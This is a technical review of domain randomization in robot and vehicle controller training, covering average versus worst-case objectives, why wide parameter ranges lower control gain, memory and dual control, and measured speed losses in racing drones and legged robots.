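# Training Controllers Against Widely Varied Counterparts: Robustness and the Cost of Caution

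## Varied counterparts in training, and what conservatism means

Domain randomization is a method of training automatic controllers in simulation by repeatedly drawing the simulation's parameters from ranges that a designer has chosen. Roboticists mostly apply it to physical quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength, but the ranges can also cover the behavior of other people and machines. In *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, Lin, Xie and Liu (2024) trained a car to join a main road from an on-ramp among simulated drivers whose habits changed with every practice run. The time gap drivers kept behind the car in front ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and their maximum braking ranged from 3.5 to 5.5 meters per second squared. At the default top speed of 8.33 meters per second, the shortest and longest time gaps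 equal about 4 and 12.5 meters, in addition to a fixed minimum distance. The merging car is 5 meters long.

The simulator, in this case the open-source traffic program SUMO, computes how such a scene develops. A policy is the learned rule that maps what a controller observes to what it does. Ten times a second, the merging car's policy takes the positions and speeds of the car and four neighbors, plus the car's own acceleration, eleven numbers in all, and returns an acceleration. A counterpart is another system, human or automatic, whose behavior affects the controller in training and may react to it. Here the counterparts are the drivers on the main road. A parameter's nominal value is the designer's single best estimate of it, such as the default time gap of one second. Range width is how far the draws may depart from that estimate, here half a second in either direction. Designers can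 reduce the width they need through system identification, which means estimating a real system's parameters from measurements.

Gain is how strongly a controller responds to a given error. A driver who closes a gap with a hard push on the pedal has a higher gain than one who closes it over half a minute. If the systems a controller must handle vary widely, there may be no single gain that works for all of them. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The error x follows xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ, where u is the control and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, the error grows in size by a tenth at every step. A controller that responds only to the present error sets uₜ = k·xₜ, and the error then dies out only if |a + k| < 1. That requires k between −2.1 and −0.1 when a = 1.1 and between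 0.1 and 2.1 when a = −1.1, so no k works for both. But the rule uₜ = −0.21·xₜ₋₁, which responds to the previous error instead, stabilizes both systems. Without control, the error is multiplied by a² over two steps, and a² is 1.21 whether a is positive or negative, so the same correction based on the previous error works for both.

That backward look is a minimal case of memory, a policy's access to past observations and actions. With more memory, a policy can infer what it is facing, for instance from how the driver behind just responded. Lee (2026) cautions in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of graduate lecture notes, that this works only if the history contains informative measurements and training teaches the policy to use them. Conditioning is more direct because the policy gets an explicit input describing the condition it faces or the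 style it should adopt, such as a number for how impatient the traffic is.

### Average return and worst case

Write ξ for one draw of the parameters and p for the distribution it comes from. J(π, ξ) is the return that a policy π can expect under ξ, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, write the usual objective of domain randomization in this form:

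> choose π to maximize the average of J(π, ξ), with ξ drawn from p.

The worst-case objective, which has a long tradition in robust control, looks only at the least favorable member of the set of conditions that the designer admits:

> choose π to maximize the smallest value of J(π, ξ) over all admitted ξ.

Designers can also minimize a policy's largest loss relative to specialist policies, each trained only for the condition in which it is tested. The loss under condition ξ is the specialist's return minus J(π, ξ). Invented returns for a merging car show how the objectives can disagree.

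| | Patient traffic | Ordinary traffic | Aggressive traffic | Average | Worst return | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for each condition | 11 | 9 | 6 | | | |
| Bold policy | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Timid policy | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

When the three kinds of traffic are equally likely, the bold policy has the higher average return, but the timid policy has the better worst-case return. The bold policy also has the smaller maximum loss, because the timid one loses 5 points in patient traffic. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) makes the general point that an average objective can give less conservative control than a worst-case one. But averaging doesn't guarantee this. If aggressive traffic makes up more than about 47 percent of the draws and the other two kinds share the rest equally, the timid policy also has the higher average return.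 Lee describes this effect in robots, where training over very different dynamics can push a policy toward actions that are safe under all of them, so that it stays cautious even on the nominal robot.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared worst-case and average-case design on the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Their worst-case method minimizes the largest loss relative to the specialist over a region that, with high probability, contains the true system. Their average-case method draws systems uniformly from the same region, and a baseline treats the nominal estimate as correct. With plenty of data, the average-case controller's excess cost falls at the best rate any method can achieve, while the bound they derive for the worst-case controller is never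 better and often worse. With little data, the worst-case controller has the advantage because it can stabilize a system that the designer knows only coarsely. They do not prove that worst-case design must do worse when data is plentiful, but their experiments suggest that it does.

Pessimism can also fail to make a controller robust. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) describes tests on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. The planner scored each candidate action by its worst, average or best result over several randomized copies of the scene. Worst-case scoring generally performed worst, and its performance declined as the number of copies grew. This planner chooses actions on the spot and trains no policy, so the result is only weak evidence against pessimism in training.

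### When the varied thing is another driver

The average objective has the same form whether ξ holds a friction coefficient or a driver's following gap. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a randomized simulator as a family of decision problems, one for each draw, and simulated traffic fits that description. In practice, though, varying the drivers differs a good deal from varying a physical parameter.

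Counterparts react. Lin and colleagues' drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula that sets a driver's acceleration to

> a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here a is the driver's maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the desired speed, δ an exponent (4 by default) and s the gap to the car ahead. The term s* is the gap the driver wants, which grows with the preferred time gap T and with the speed at which the driver is closing on the car ahead. If a merging car slips in and halves s, the last term quadruples and the driver brakes. The merging policy therefore creates part of the conditions it meets, whereas a robot's policy cannot change the mass of the robot's arm. A policy that never presses into a gap gathers no evidence on whether drivers would have opened one, and widening the range of T does not by itself supply that evidence. These simulated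 drivers react by a fixed rule, but in self-play, where a policy trains among copies of itself, the counterparts change whenever the policy does.

A driver's parameters are also correlated with one another. Kim and Mahmassani, in *Correlated Parameters in Driving Behavior Models*, fitted car-following models to the recorded trajectories of individual drivers and found statistically significant correlations. Lin and colleagues gave each parameter its own bell curve and describe no dependence between them, so a single draw may combine habits that rarely occur in one person. Physical parameters can be correlated too (a heavier limb normally has more inertia), and Lee warns that implausible combinations can teach a policy the wrong lessons. The problem is harder to fix for drivers. *Strengthening the Case for a Bayesian Approach to Car-following Model Calibration* (2019) notes that even a joint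 distribution fitted to data can produce unrealistic driving, and describes past attempts to calibrate a simulator driver by driver that resulted in excessive crashes.

The number of counterparts can also vary. A robot arm carries one payload at a time, but a merging car may meet two vehicles or twenty, and a sender on a shared network link may compete with any number of others. Lin and colleagues' merging policy has room in its input for exactly four neighbors. They trained it at one traffic density and raised the density only in testing.

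Last, counterparts may change after deployment. Tires also change as they wear, but slowly and in a way engineers can measure. In 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, changed how its cars drive. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) describes cars that hesitate for less time, pass obstacles more closely and overtake more quickly. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that the company wanted the cars to be "confidently assertive", and that one startled a pedestrian in a crosswalk by accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front. A delivery robot trained to cross in front of the older, more hesitant cars could then have met behavior outside its training ranges, even though the robot itself had not changed.

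### Four things called conservative

A controller is conservative when its response is weaker, slower or more yielding than the conditions it meets require. Engineers use the word for at least four behaviors: low gain, large safety margins, yielding to others, and low speed. A controller can show one without the rest, and the Intelligent Driver Model sets three of them with separate parameters. The factor a multiplies the whole response, so a small a means low gain. A large T means a large safety margin, and a low v₀ means low speed. The formula does not include yielding, the readiness to let others go first. Lane-changing models represent it by the size of gap that a driver will accept.

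Low gain, low speed and yielding each need their own measure. Low gain shows in response time, for example how long a car takes to restore its gap after the car ahead slows down. Low speed shows in progress. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports safety and progress separately, as crash percentage and distance traveled, for different pairings of traffic scenario and driver behavior. Detecting yielding requires looking at its effect on others, such as how hard the car behind must brake or how long a queue waits. Lin and colleagues include part of this effect in their reward, which falls when the first car behind the merging car brakes.

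Safety margins are the hardest of the four behaviors to judge, since a two-second gap may be timid in one stream of traffic and right in another. A useful test is to train a specialist policy for exactly that traffic, then compare how closely it drives and how much more return it earns. The difference in return also reflects the other three behaviors, provided that the reward penalizes them and the specialist was trained well. Slowness alone is weak evidence of conservatism. On a simulated freeway, Lin and colleagues' policy trained with randomization averaged 15.83 meters per second, compared with 16.39 for a policy trained without it, but it collided less often and earned more reward.

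A success rate can miss all four. Lin and colleagues count any episode that ends without a collision as a success, so a car that responds sluggishly, keeps enormous gaps, gives way to everybody and crawls up the ramp could score 100 percent. Their merging results may reflect this problem. In traffic from LimSim, a simulator whose vehicles plan their own trajectories, the randomized policy succeeded in 98.2 percent of 1,000 episodes and the unrandomized one in 95.2 percent. Yet the randomized policy's average reward was lower, at −0.0069 against +0.0029. The reward adds 1 for arriving and subtracts 1 for a collision. If every collision-free episode ended in an arrival, the randomized policy would average about 0.96 points per episode from those two terms, so the other penalties must have subtracted more than that. Those penalties cover bad positioning between neighbors, jerky motion, stopping,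 and making the follower brake. The paper does not break them down, so the policy may have been driving timidly or roughly. A second table in the paper shows a smaller deficit for the same traffic setting, −0.0001 against +0.0039.

Averages over p also hide differences between policies, since a policy that is timid only among aggressive drivers can score the same as one that is slightly timid everywhere. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of learning methods for robots, recommends reporting performance for groups of conditions as well as the overall average.

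Anyone who trains a controller this way must decide how to set the ranges. *Physical AI* warns that overly broad ranges produce cautious policies without fixing the failures seen in deployment, and that a range containing the true value helps little if the sampling distribution p puts almost no probability near it. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), narrow randomization often improved on nominal training when the test conditions were centered on the nominal values. Broader randomization could shrink the gain, and the best width depended on both the task and the learning algorithm. In a 2025 analysis by Fujinami and colleagues, the bound on excess cost contains a term that grows with the variance of the sampling distribution. Setting the variance to zero would remove that term, but it would also remove the protection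 that randomization offers when data are scarce. All of this evidence concerns physical parameters, and it may not carry over to counterparts that react.

Another question is whether cautious controllers disrupt their neighbors as well as losing time themselves. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. His colleague David Margines argued that an assertive driver is more predictable to others, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025). Both speak for a company with an interest in faster trips, and SFist notes that it had not seen the data behind the claim. For a line of cars, engineers make the question exact by asking whether the line has string stability, meaning that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. A follower that responds too weakly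 can destroy string stability.

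## A worked calculation of how a wide range lowers the gain

A model with a single variable is enough to show how training over a wide range weakens a controller's response. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any particular vehicle or network. A controller observes an error x, for example the number of meters missing from the gap it wants to the car ahead, and makes a correction of size kx, where k is its gain. A counterpart then amplifies the correction or cancels part of it. If the car slows to open the gap and the driver ahead speeds up, the gap opens faster than the car's own braking would explain. If the driver ahead slows too, part of the correction is lost. Let b stand for the effectiveness of the correction after the counterpart has reacted. The next error is then

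> (1 − bk)·x.

At b = 1 the correction has its nominal effect. At b = 4 the counterpart quadruples that effect, and at b = 1/4 it reduces it to a quarter. If b were known, setting k = 1/b would remove the error in one step. The designer does not know b, so for each training run they draw a new value from the range 1/r to r, where r is the range width. Setting r = 1 means training on the nominal value alone. The draws are log-uniform, meaning that equal ratios are equally likely, so b falls between 1 and 2 as often as it falls between 1/2 and 1.

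### The best gain for a given range

Suppose first that the designer wants the smallest average squared error after one step. Writing E for the average over draws, the quantity to minimize is

> E[(1 − bk)²] = 1 − 2k·E[b] + k²·E[b²],

which is lowest at k = E[b]/E[b²]. For log-uniform draws, E[b] = (r − 1/r)/(2 ln r) and E[b²] = (r² − 1/r²)/(4 ln r). Since r² − 1/r² equals (r − 1/r)(r + 1/r), most of the terms cancel and leave

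> k = 2/(r + 1/r).

Now suppose the designer cares only about the worst case. The largest remaining error occurs at one end of the range. When b = 1/r, the correction is too weak and leaves a fraction 1 − k/r of the error. When b = r, it may overshoot and leave a fraction kr − 1 on the other side. Raising k shrinks the first fraction and increases the second, so the best gain makes them equal. Solving 1 − k/r = kr − 1 gives k = 2/(r + 1/r) again.

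The two answers agree because the draws are log-uniform. Raising k by one percent shifts the whole range of products bk up by one percent, which removes a small share of cases at the bottom and adds an equal share at the top. The average loss is therefore lowest when the losses at the two ends match, which is also the condition that minimizes the worst-case loss. This holds for any loss that grows with the size of 1 − bk, including the error after ten steps as well as after one. With other distributions, the two objectives can give different gains. If the designer draws b uniformly between 1/4 and 4, four fifths of the draws lie above 1, and the gain with the best one-step average falls to 0.37, compared with 0.47 for the worst case, so an average objective can be more cautious than a worst-case one.

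| Range of b | Best gain k | Steps to get below a tenth of the error at b = 1 | Same, at either end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only (r = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 to 2 (r = 2) | 0.8 | 2 | 5 |
| 1/4 to 4 (r = 4) | 0.47 | 4 | 19 |

With r = 4 and b = 1, the controller leaves 53 percent of the error after one step, and 28, 15 and 8 percent after the next three. A specialist policy would have removed all of the error in one step, so the controller is conservative in the sense that its gain is low.

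In return, the controller is stable across the whole range. With k = 1 and b = 4, each step multiplies the error by −3, so an error of 1 meter becomes −3, then 9, then −27. With k = 0.47, the error shrinks everywhere in the range, though at either end each step leaves 88 percent of it. The lower gain protects only against strong counterparts. Against the weakest one, at b = 1/4, a controller with k = 1 would also be stable, and would need 9 steps instead of 19.

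The protection also ends slightly beyond the edge of the range. An error shrinks only if bk is below 2, so the gain for r = 4 fails once b reaches 4.25, and the gain for r = 2 fails once b reaches 2.5. Widening the range from r = 2 to r = 4 therefore adds two steps in the nominal case but keeps the controller stable for values of b between 2.5 and 4.25. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often such counterparts occur and what a diverging error would do.

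### What one remembered step is worth

So far the controller has had no memory. Suppose it can remember one step, that nothing disturbs the error, and that b stays the same throughout the run. After its first action it has two errors to compare, x₀ and x₁, and it can compute

> b = (1 − x₁/x₀)/k.

It then switches to the gain 1/b, and the error is zero after the second step for every b in the range. The width of the range therefore affects the error only in the first step. The choice of the first gain matters little here, because the controller can calculate b exactly from the first step with any nonzero k.

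This rule is nonlinear because it divides one error by another, and some problems require a nonlinear rule. A linear rule with one step of memory was enough for the system with growth of 1.1 or −1.1. Fujinami and colleagues also give an example in which the direction of the control's effect is unknown, with b equal to 1.1 or −1.1. No linear controller, with or without memory, stabilizes both versions. If the two signs are equally likely, E[b] is zero and so is the averaging gain k = E[b]/E[b²], so the best fixed response is to do nothing. A controller that applies a small push, measures which way the error moves and then chooses its sign would avoid this problem, at least without noise.

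Noise makes the inference less reliable. If a random disturbance w adds to the error after the first action, the computed value of b is off by w/(k·x₀). Suppose the initial error is 1 and the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimate then typically misses by about 0.21 with k = 0.47, and by 0.1 with k = 1. When the true b is 1/4, a miss of 0.21 can lead the controller to compute 0.04 and use a gain of 25. A cautious first action therefore corrects little of the error and provides little information about b, and each later step provides less as the error shrinks toward the size of the noise.

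Control theorists call this dual control, because every action both regulates the system and probes it. Fujinami and colleagues point out that domain randomization becomes a dual control problem when the policy can use its history in any way, and that such problems are generally intractable. They restrict the policy to a weighted sum of the last H observations and increase H whenever training stalls. In one test, they sampled ten versions of a simulated pendulum, with mass and length each between 0.5 and 5.0, and searched for a single policy to control them all. The cost began to fall substantially only at H = 5. With less memory, the gains grew rapidly instead, which suggests that the ten pendulums were hard to stabilize together.

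A changing counterpart does more damage than noise. Suppose the controller has measured b = 1/4 and set its gain to 4. If b then jumps to 4, the next step multiplies the error by −15, compared with −0.88 under the cautious fixed gain. Slow change is much less of a problem. If b can change by at most a factor s per step, the remembered value is within a factor s of the current one, and the best worst-case gain is 2/(s + 1/s) times 1/b, where b is the remembered value. For changes of up to 20 percent, that is 98 percent of the specialist's gain. If a policy has memory and good measurements, its designer can therefore draw b from a wide range between runs and still get a strong response, because the policy only has to be cautious about changes within a run.

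At the other extreme, b is independent from one step to the next, so the controller has nothing to learn from the past. *Sensitivity Analysis of Optimal Linear Random Parameter Systems* (Parikh, 1979), a master's thesis that applies control theory to economics, treats this case and calls such parameters "white". It is still not optimal in this case to act as though the estimates were correct.

A value of b measured under a gentle action may also be wrong for a forceful one when counterparts react, as merging drivers do.

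### Several controllers correcting the same error

If N copies of the controller act on the same error x, each making the correction kx at the same moment, with b = 1, the next error is (1 − Nk)·x. The error shrinks only if Nk is below 2. With k = 1, two copies reverse the error's sign at every step without reducing its size, and three copies double its size at every step. With k = 0.8, the error shrinks with two copies but grows with three. With k = 0.47, it shrinks with four copies but grows with five.

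These limits of two and four copies match the values of r that gave the two gains. To any one copy, the other three act as a counterpart that quadruples its correction, so N takes the place of b. If the designer knows only that N lies between 1 and 4, the gain with the best worst case is 2/(1 + 4) = 0.4. A low gain, which seems like pure loss when the controller is alone, can make coexistence possible. Congestion control is a practical example, because many senders on a network link respond to the same signs of overload.

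When controllers have different gains, the same limit applies to the sum of their gains. One controller with k = 1 can join three with k = 0.3, since the total is 1.9, but two with k = 1 cannot correct the same error stably, because their total is 2. The high-gain controller in the mixed group uses stability margin that the low-gain controllers leave free. A trial of one high-gain controller among low-gain ones can therefore succeed without showing what would happen if every controller had a high gain.

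Memory helps here only if the group stays the same. Four copies that start together with k = 0.47 will each compute b = 4, switch to a gain of 1/4 and together clear the error. But if a controller learned b = 1 while it was alone and kept a gain of 1, and three copies with the same history then arrive, the four together will triple the size of the error at every step.

### Where width leaves the gain alone or raises it

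The calculation concerns uncertainty about how well a correction works. Other kinds of uncertainty behave differently. If a random disturbance adds to the error at every step, the average squared next error rises by the variance of the disturbance whatever k is, so the best k stays where it was. The same holds for the linear quadratic regulator. The formula for its optimal gain, as Fujinami and colleagues give it in their 2025 analysis, contains the dynamics and the cost weights but no noise term. (Noise in the measurement is another matter. A controller that acts directly on a noisy reading multiplies the noise by k, and that does favor a lower gain.)

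Uncertainty about how fast the error grows on its own can even raise the gain. Let the next error be (a − k)·x, where a is the unknown growth factor and the correction works exactly as intended. The gain that minimizes the average squared next error is the mean of a, so the width of the range has no effect. When the designer also considers errors far into the future and penalizes control effort, a wider range raises the gain. In a scalar example from the 2025 analysis, the true growth factor is 1.05 and the penalty on squared control effort is 1,000 times the penalty on squared error. A designer who trusts an estimate of 1.01 gets a gain of about 0.042. Each step then multiplies the error by 1.008, and the controller fails. If the designer instead allows for any range of growth factors within 0.3 to 1.8 and designs for the largest value in that range, the error shrinks for every factor in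 it. The regulator formula gives a gain of about 0.2 when the largest value is 1.1, and about 1.24 when it is 1.8.

In traffic, then, uncertainty about how fast a gap will close by itself is a reason to brake harder, while uncertainty about how strongly other drivers will respond to the braking is a reason to brake more gently. Randomizing a simulated driver's parameters usually creates both kinds of uncertainty, so the width of the ranges alone doesn't determine whether training will produce a weaker or stronger controller.

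### The uncertainty threshold principle

When growth and effectiveness are both unpredictable at every step, there is a point beyond which no gain is good enough. Let the next error be (a − bk)·x, with a and b drawn independently of each other and afresh at each step. The best gain leaves an average squared next error of

> E[a²] − E[a]²·E[b]²/E[b²]

times the present squared error. If this number is 1 or more, the average squared error never dies away, however the designer chooses k. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, used a scalar linear-quadratic example to show that the problem of controlling such a system over an infinite horizon has no solution once the parameter uncertainty passes a threshold that can be calculated. Ku and Athans (1977), in *Further results on the uncertainty threshold principle*, added results for a specific problem with several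 variables. Parikh found the general extension to several variables analytically intractable.

Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, treat the case in which the growth factor a is known and only the effectiveness is random. They define a capacity, measured in bits, for the rate at which a controller can remove uncertainty through an unreliable actuator, and show that it can stabilize the system if this capacity exceeds the logarithm of a. The capacity depends on how strict a form of stability the designer demands. For log-uniform effectiveness between 1/4 and 4, their formula gives these limits:

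- The error stays bounded for every possible sequence of draws if it grows by less than a factor of about 1.13 per step.
- The average squared error stays bounded up to a factor of about 1.66.
- Beyond about 2.33, no strategy keeps the error stable in any sense.

In this example, there is no such threshold if the error does not grow by itself. The best gain for a range of width r leaves at most a fraction (r² − 1)/(r² + 1) of the error, which is below 1 however large r becomes. A wide range therefore slows the correction, but prevents it only if the error also grows by itself.

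The threshold applies only indirectly to domain randomization, which usually draws the parameters once and holds them for the whole run. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* contrasts the two settings and notes that redrawing at every step gives robustness mainly in an average sense. A constant b is harder for a controller with one fixed gain, because an unlucky draw lasts the whole run. With r = 4, such a controller can tolerate growth of only 1.13 per step, compared with 1.66 in the mean-square sense when b changes at every step. A controller with memory finds a constant b easier to handle, because without noise it can work out b after one step and then cancel any growth.

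### Recent theory for linear systems

Researchers have proved results about domain randomization mainly for the linear quadratic regulator. Over an infinite horizon, a controller that fails to stabilize some part of the sampled range has infinite cost there, so its average cost is also infinite. Fujinami and colleagues accordingly describe averaging as enforcing stability with high probability over the sampled region. In the scalar example with r = 4, this rules out every gain above 0.5, even if strong counterparts make up only one draw in a million. A counterpart's rarity affects only the choice among gains that stabilize the whole range. Practical training softens this constraint because its runs are finite and may never sample the rarest cases.

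The average-case method in the same 2025 analysis also gives a rule for width, because the region it samples narrows as data accumulate. But its guarantee requires that region's diameter to be at most 1/(256·P⁵), where P is the specialist's cost in the scalar case. For the system with growth 1.05, that is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, while a direct calculation shows that a single gain can cope with growth factors 0.75 away on either side. The theorem supports shrinking the range as knowledge improves, but a designer couldn't use it to choose how wide the range should be.

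Other work examines whether training finds the best gain. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* proves that gradient descent on the average cost finds it when the sampled systems lie close together. The method needs a starting gain that stabilizes all of them. To find one, it first discounts the future so heavily that even a gain of zero has a finite cost, then gradually removes the discount. In numerical experiments, differences between the systems made the method fail only when no single gain could stabilize them all. On a real rotary pendulum, the randomized controller succeeded more often than one that took coarse parameter estimates as true. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives another algorithm, which keeps every sampled system stable and lowers the average cost at each iteration. Cui and Braatz (2026), in *LQR for Systems with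 Probabilistic Parametric Uncertainties*, combine policy optimization with polynomial chaos, which represents the effect of uncertain parameters by polynomials.

The 2025 policy-gradient paper also tests the entropic risk measure, an objective with adjustable pessimism. It approaches the average as its setting nears zero and the worst case as the setting grows, so a designer can adjust pessimism separately from range width. More pessimism need not weaken the response. In the scalar example with log-uniform draws, the setting would not change the gain. With uniform draws between 1/4 and 4, moving it all the way toward the worst case would raise the gain from 0.37 to 0.47.

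## The measured cost of wide ranges in racing drones and legged robots

Experiments that randomize only physical quantities, such as mass and motor strength, give the cleanest measurements of how much performance a controller loses when trained on a wide range, although they leave out how counterparts react. The most complete set comes from Delft University of Technology, where Ferede, Blaha and colleagues raced two small quadcopters through a course of gates (*One Net to Rule Them All*, 2025).

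The two drones are named for their propeller sizes, 3 inches and 5 inches, and they handle very differently. The 3-inch drone has about half the thrust of the 5-inch one relative to its weight, and its motors are less than half as effective at pitching it. The course is a figure eight with seven square gates, each 1.5 meters wide. A policy receives 20 numbers, including the drone's position relative to the next gate, its velocity and its propeller speeds, and returns four motor commands. In training, it earned reward for progress toward the next gate and lost 10 points for a collision. A collision or a missed gate ended the episode, which otherwise lasted 12 seconds.

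The team estimated each craft's parameters from manual flights. For each craft, they trained four policies, randomly varying each estimate by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent. They also trained one general policy for both craft, with ranges that covered both sets of estimates and the values between them. For example, the thrust parameter is 14.3 on the small craft and 27.1 on the large one, so they trained the general policy with values from 10 to 30. Every policy had the same network and number of training steps, 100 million.

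### Speed lost and crashes avoided

The first table gives averages over 1,000 simulated runs of each policy on its own craft, and of the general policy on both.

| Range | 3-inch: reward | Gates passed | Crashes | 5-inch: reward | Gates passed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.6 | 46 | 0.6% | 99.4 | 59 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 77.6 | 46 | 0.3% | 92.8 | 55 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 69.0 | 43 | 0.0% | 88.3 | 58 | 0.3% |
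| 30% | 60.0 | 41 | 0.0% | 74.0 | 49 | 0.1% |
| General | 64.7 | 40 | 5.4% | 76.8 | 52 | 1.2% |

In simulation, the policies trained without randomization had the highest reward. A randomization range of 30 percent reduced reward by about a quarter on both craft and nearly eliminated crashes, which were already rare. Every policy trained on a single craft crashed in at least 99.8 percent of attempts to fly the other. Even at 30 percent, the ranges for the two craft do not overlap. The thrust parameter goes no higher than 18.6 for the small craft and no lower than 19.0 for the large one.

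The team then flew each policy three times on the real craft, starting with a full battery and ending with a nearly empty one. They also repeated each flight in simulation from the same starting conditions. The next table gives averages over the three flights.

| Range | 3-inch: speed in flight (m/s) | Speed in simulation | Gates in flight | 5-inch: speed in flight (m/s) | Speed in simulation | Gates in flight |
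|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5 | 8.8 | 6 | 7.3 | 11.3 | 10 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 8.5 | 39 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 46 |
| 20% | 6.5 | 7.6 | 35 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 48 |
| 30% | 6.4 | 6.9 | 37 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 42 |
| General | 6.4 | 8.6 | 31 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 46 |

Policies trained without randomization performed best in simulation but worst in real flight. They flew fairly fast but soon stopped passing through the gates. A randomization range of 10 percent was enough to prevent this, and wider ranges mostly reduced speed. Widening the range from 10 to 30 percent slowed the small drone by about 10 percent and the large one by 19 percent.

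In the simulated repeats, the same widening reduced speed by 19 and 24 percent. The reduction was larger in simulation than on the real craft because the policies with narrow ranges lost more speed when they moved to the real craft. On the small craft, the 10 percent policy lost 16 percent of its simulated speed and the 30 percent policy lost 7 percent. A designer who chooses a width by comparing speeds in the nominal simulator will therefore tend to choose one that is too narrow.

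Speed didn't fully determine how many gates a policy passed. On the large craft, the 20 percent policy was slower than the 10 percent policy but passed more gates, because it flew about 2.0 meters per gate instead of 2.2. On the small craft, the 30 percent policy passed only two fewer gates than the 10 percent policy. Ferede and colleagues also calculated that the fastest possible lap for the large craft, ignoring drag, takes 1.07 seconds. Their fastest policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in flight. When they required the computed path to pass through the centers of the gates, the optimum rose to 1.53 seconds. Most of the gap in simulation therefore came from keeping well clear of the gate edges, which the team attributes to the reward.

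These comparisons rest on few policies. Each randomized policy's three flights had speeds within about 2 percent of one another, so the draining battery hardly mattered. But the team appear to have trained each policy only once, and we cannot tell from repeated flights whether one training run happened to turn out better than another. The drop from 10 to 30 percent is more convincing than the smaller differences because it occurs on both craft, in simulation and in flight.

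The rules of the race explain a loss of this size better than the one-variable calculation does. In that calculation, if the effectiveness b is uniform between 0.7 and 1.3, the gain with the best average is 0.97 and the gain with the best worst case is exactly 1, so a range of 30 percent should barely weaken the response. In the race, a missed gate ends the episode and forfeits all later reward, so a policy does well to slow down when its thrust is uncertain. If this explanation is right, the drones were conservative in speed and safety margin, and their gain may have changed little.

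A neural network can apply different gains in different situations. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) compares a learned quadcopter controller with a classical one tuned under the same randomization. Training and tuning used ranges of 0, 20 or 40 percent for mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio, and both controllers were then tested in 1,000 random trials at 20 percent. The paper concludes that randomization works better for the learned controller.

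### Which parameters cause the loss

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) found a similar loss of speed in an earlier experiment on the Laikago, a four-legged robot made by Unitree, and traced part of the loss to a single parameter. Policies trained with randomization reached a top trotting speed of 0.9 meters per second, compared with 1.1 without it, both in simulation and on the real robot. Training varied mass by up to 20 percent either way, inertia and the stiffness of the motor control by up to 50 percent either way, and latency, the delay before a command takes effect, from 0 to 20 milliseconds.

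The real Laikago did not need the protection of randomization, since policies trained without it worked on the first attempt. While trotting, the robot carried an extra 10 kilograms and tolerated 16 milliseconds of added latency. Its actual latency was below 4 milliseconds.

Xie and colleagues base their explanation on a different gait, pacing, in which the two legs on one side swing together. They trained pacing policies that received no measurement of body velocity, with and without randomization, and tested in simulation how much disturbance each could take. Randomization raised the tolerable latency from 12 to 38 milliseconds, which made the policies robust to a delay that the robot never had. But it lowered the payload the robot could carry from 18 to 9 kilograms and the sideways push it could withstand from 22 to 13 newtons.

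Delay is an expensive thing to guard against, as a small change to the one-variable model shows. If each correction arrives one step late, the error follows

> xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − k·xₜ₋₁.

With the delay, the error dies out only if the gain k is below 1, compared with 2 without the delay, and it dies out fastest at k = 1/4. If the designer does not know whether there is a delay, the gain with the best worst case is about 0.38, which leaves 62 percent of the error after each step even when there is no delay. In training, the Laikago's policy chose a new action every 26 milliseconds, so a latency of up to 20 milliseconds could be most of a step.

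Latency may not be what slowed the trot. The trotting policies trained with all four ranges at once, and a motor stiffness that varies threefold could also make a policy cautious. Xie and colleagues also trained a policy with randomized latency alone. It tolerated 32 milliseconds of latency, compared with 17 for a policy trained without randomization, but they report no top speed for it. They advise randomizing only the parameters whose errors threaten the transfer to the real robot. Randomization did not help when they removed the velocity measurement or made the motor control four times as stiff, and policies trained with and without it failed on the real robot.

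A test on a model racing car separates the parameters more directly. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a one-eighth-scale car on a 17-meter track. They multiplied parameters by random factors from a bell curve centered on 1, with a standard deviation of 0, 2, 5 or 10 percent. For some policies they varied only tire friction, and for others they also varied the mass, inertia, weight distribution and remaining vehicle parameters. They then recorded each policy's lap times over 20 laps and its off-track error, which adds up how far and for how long the car strays beyond the edge of the track.

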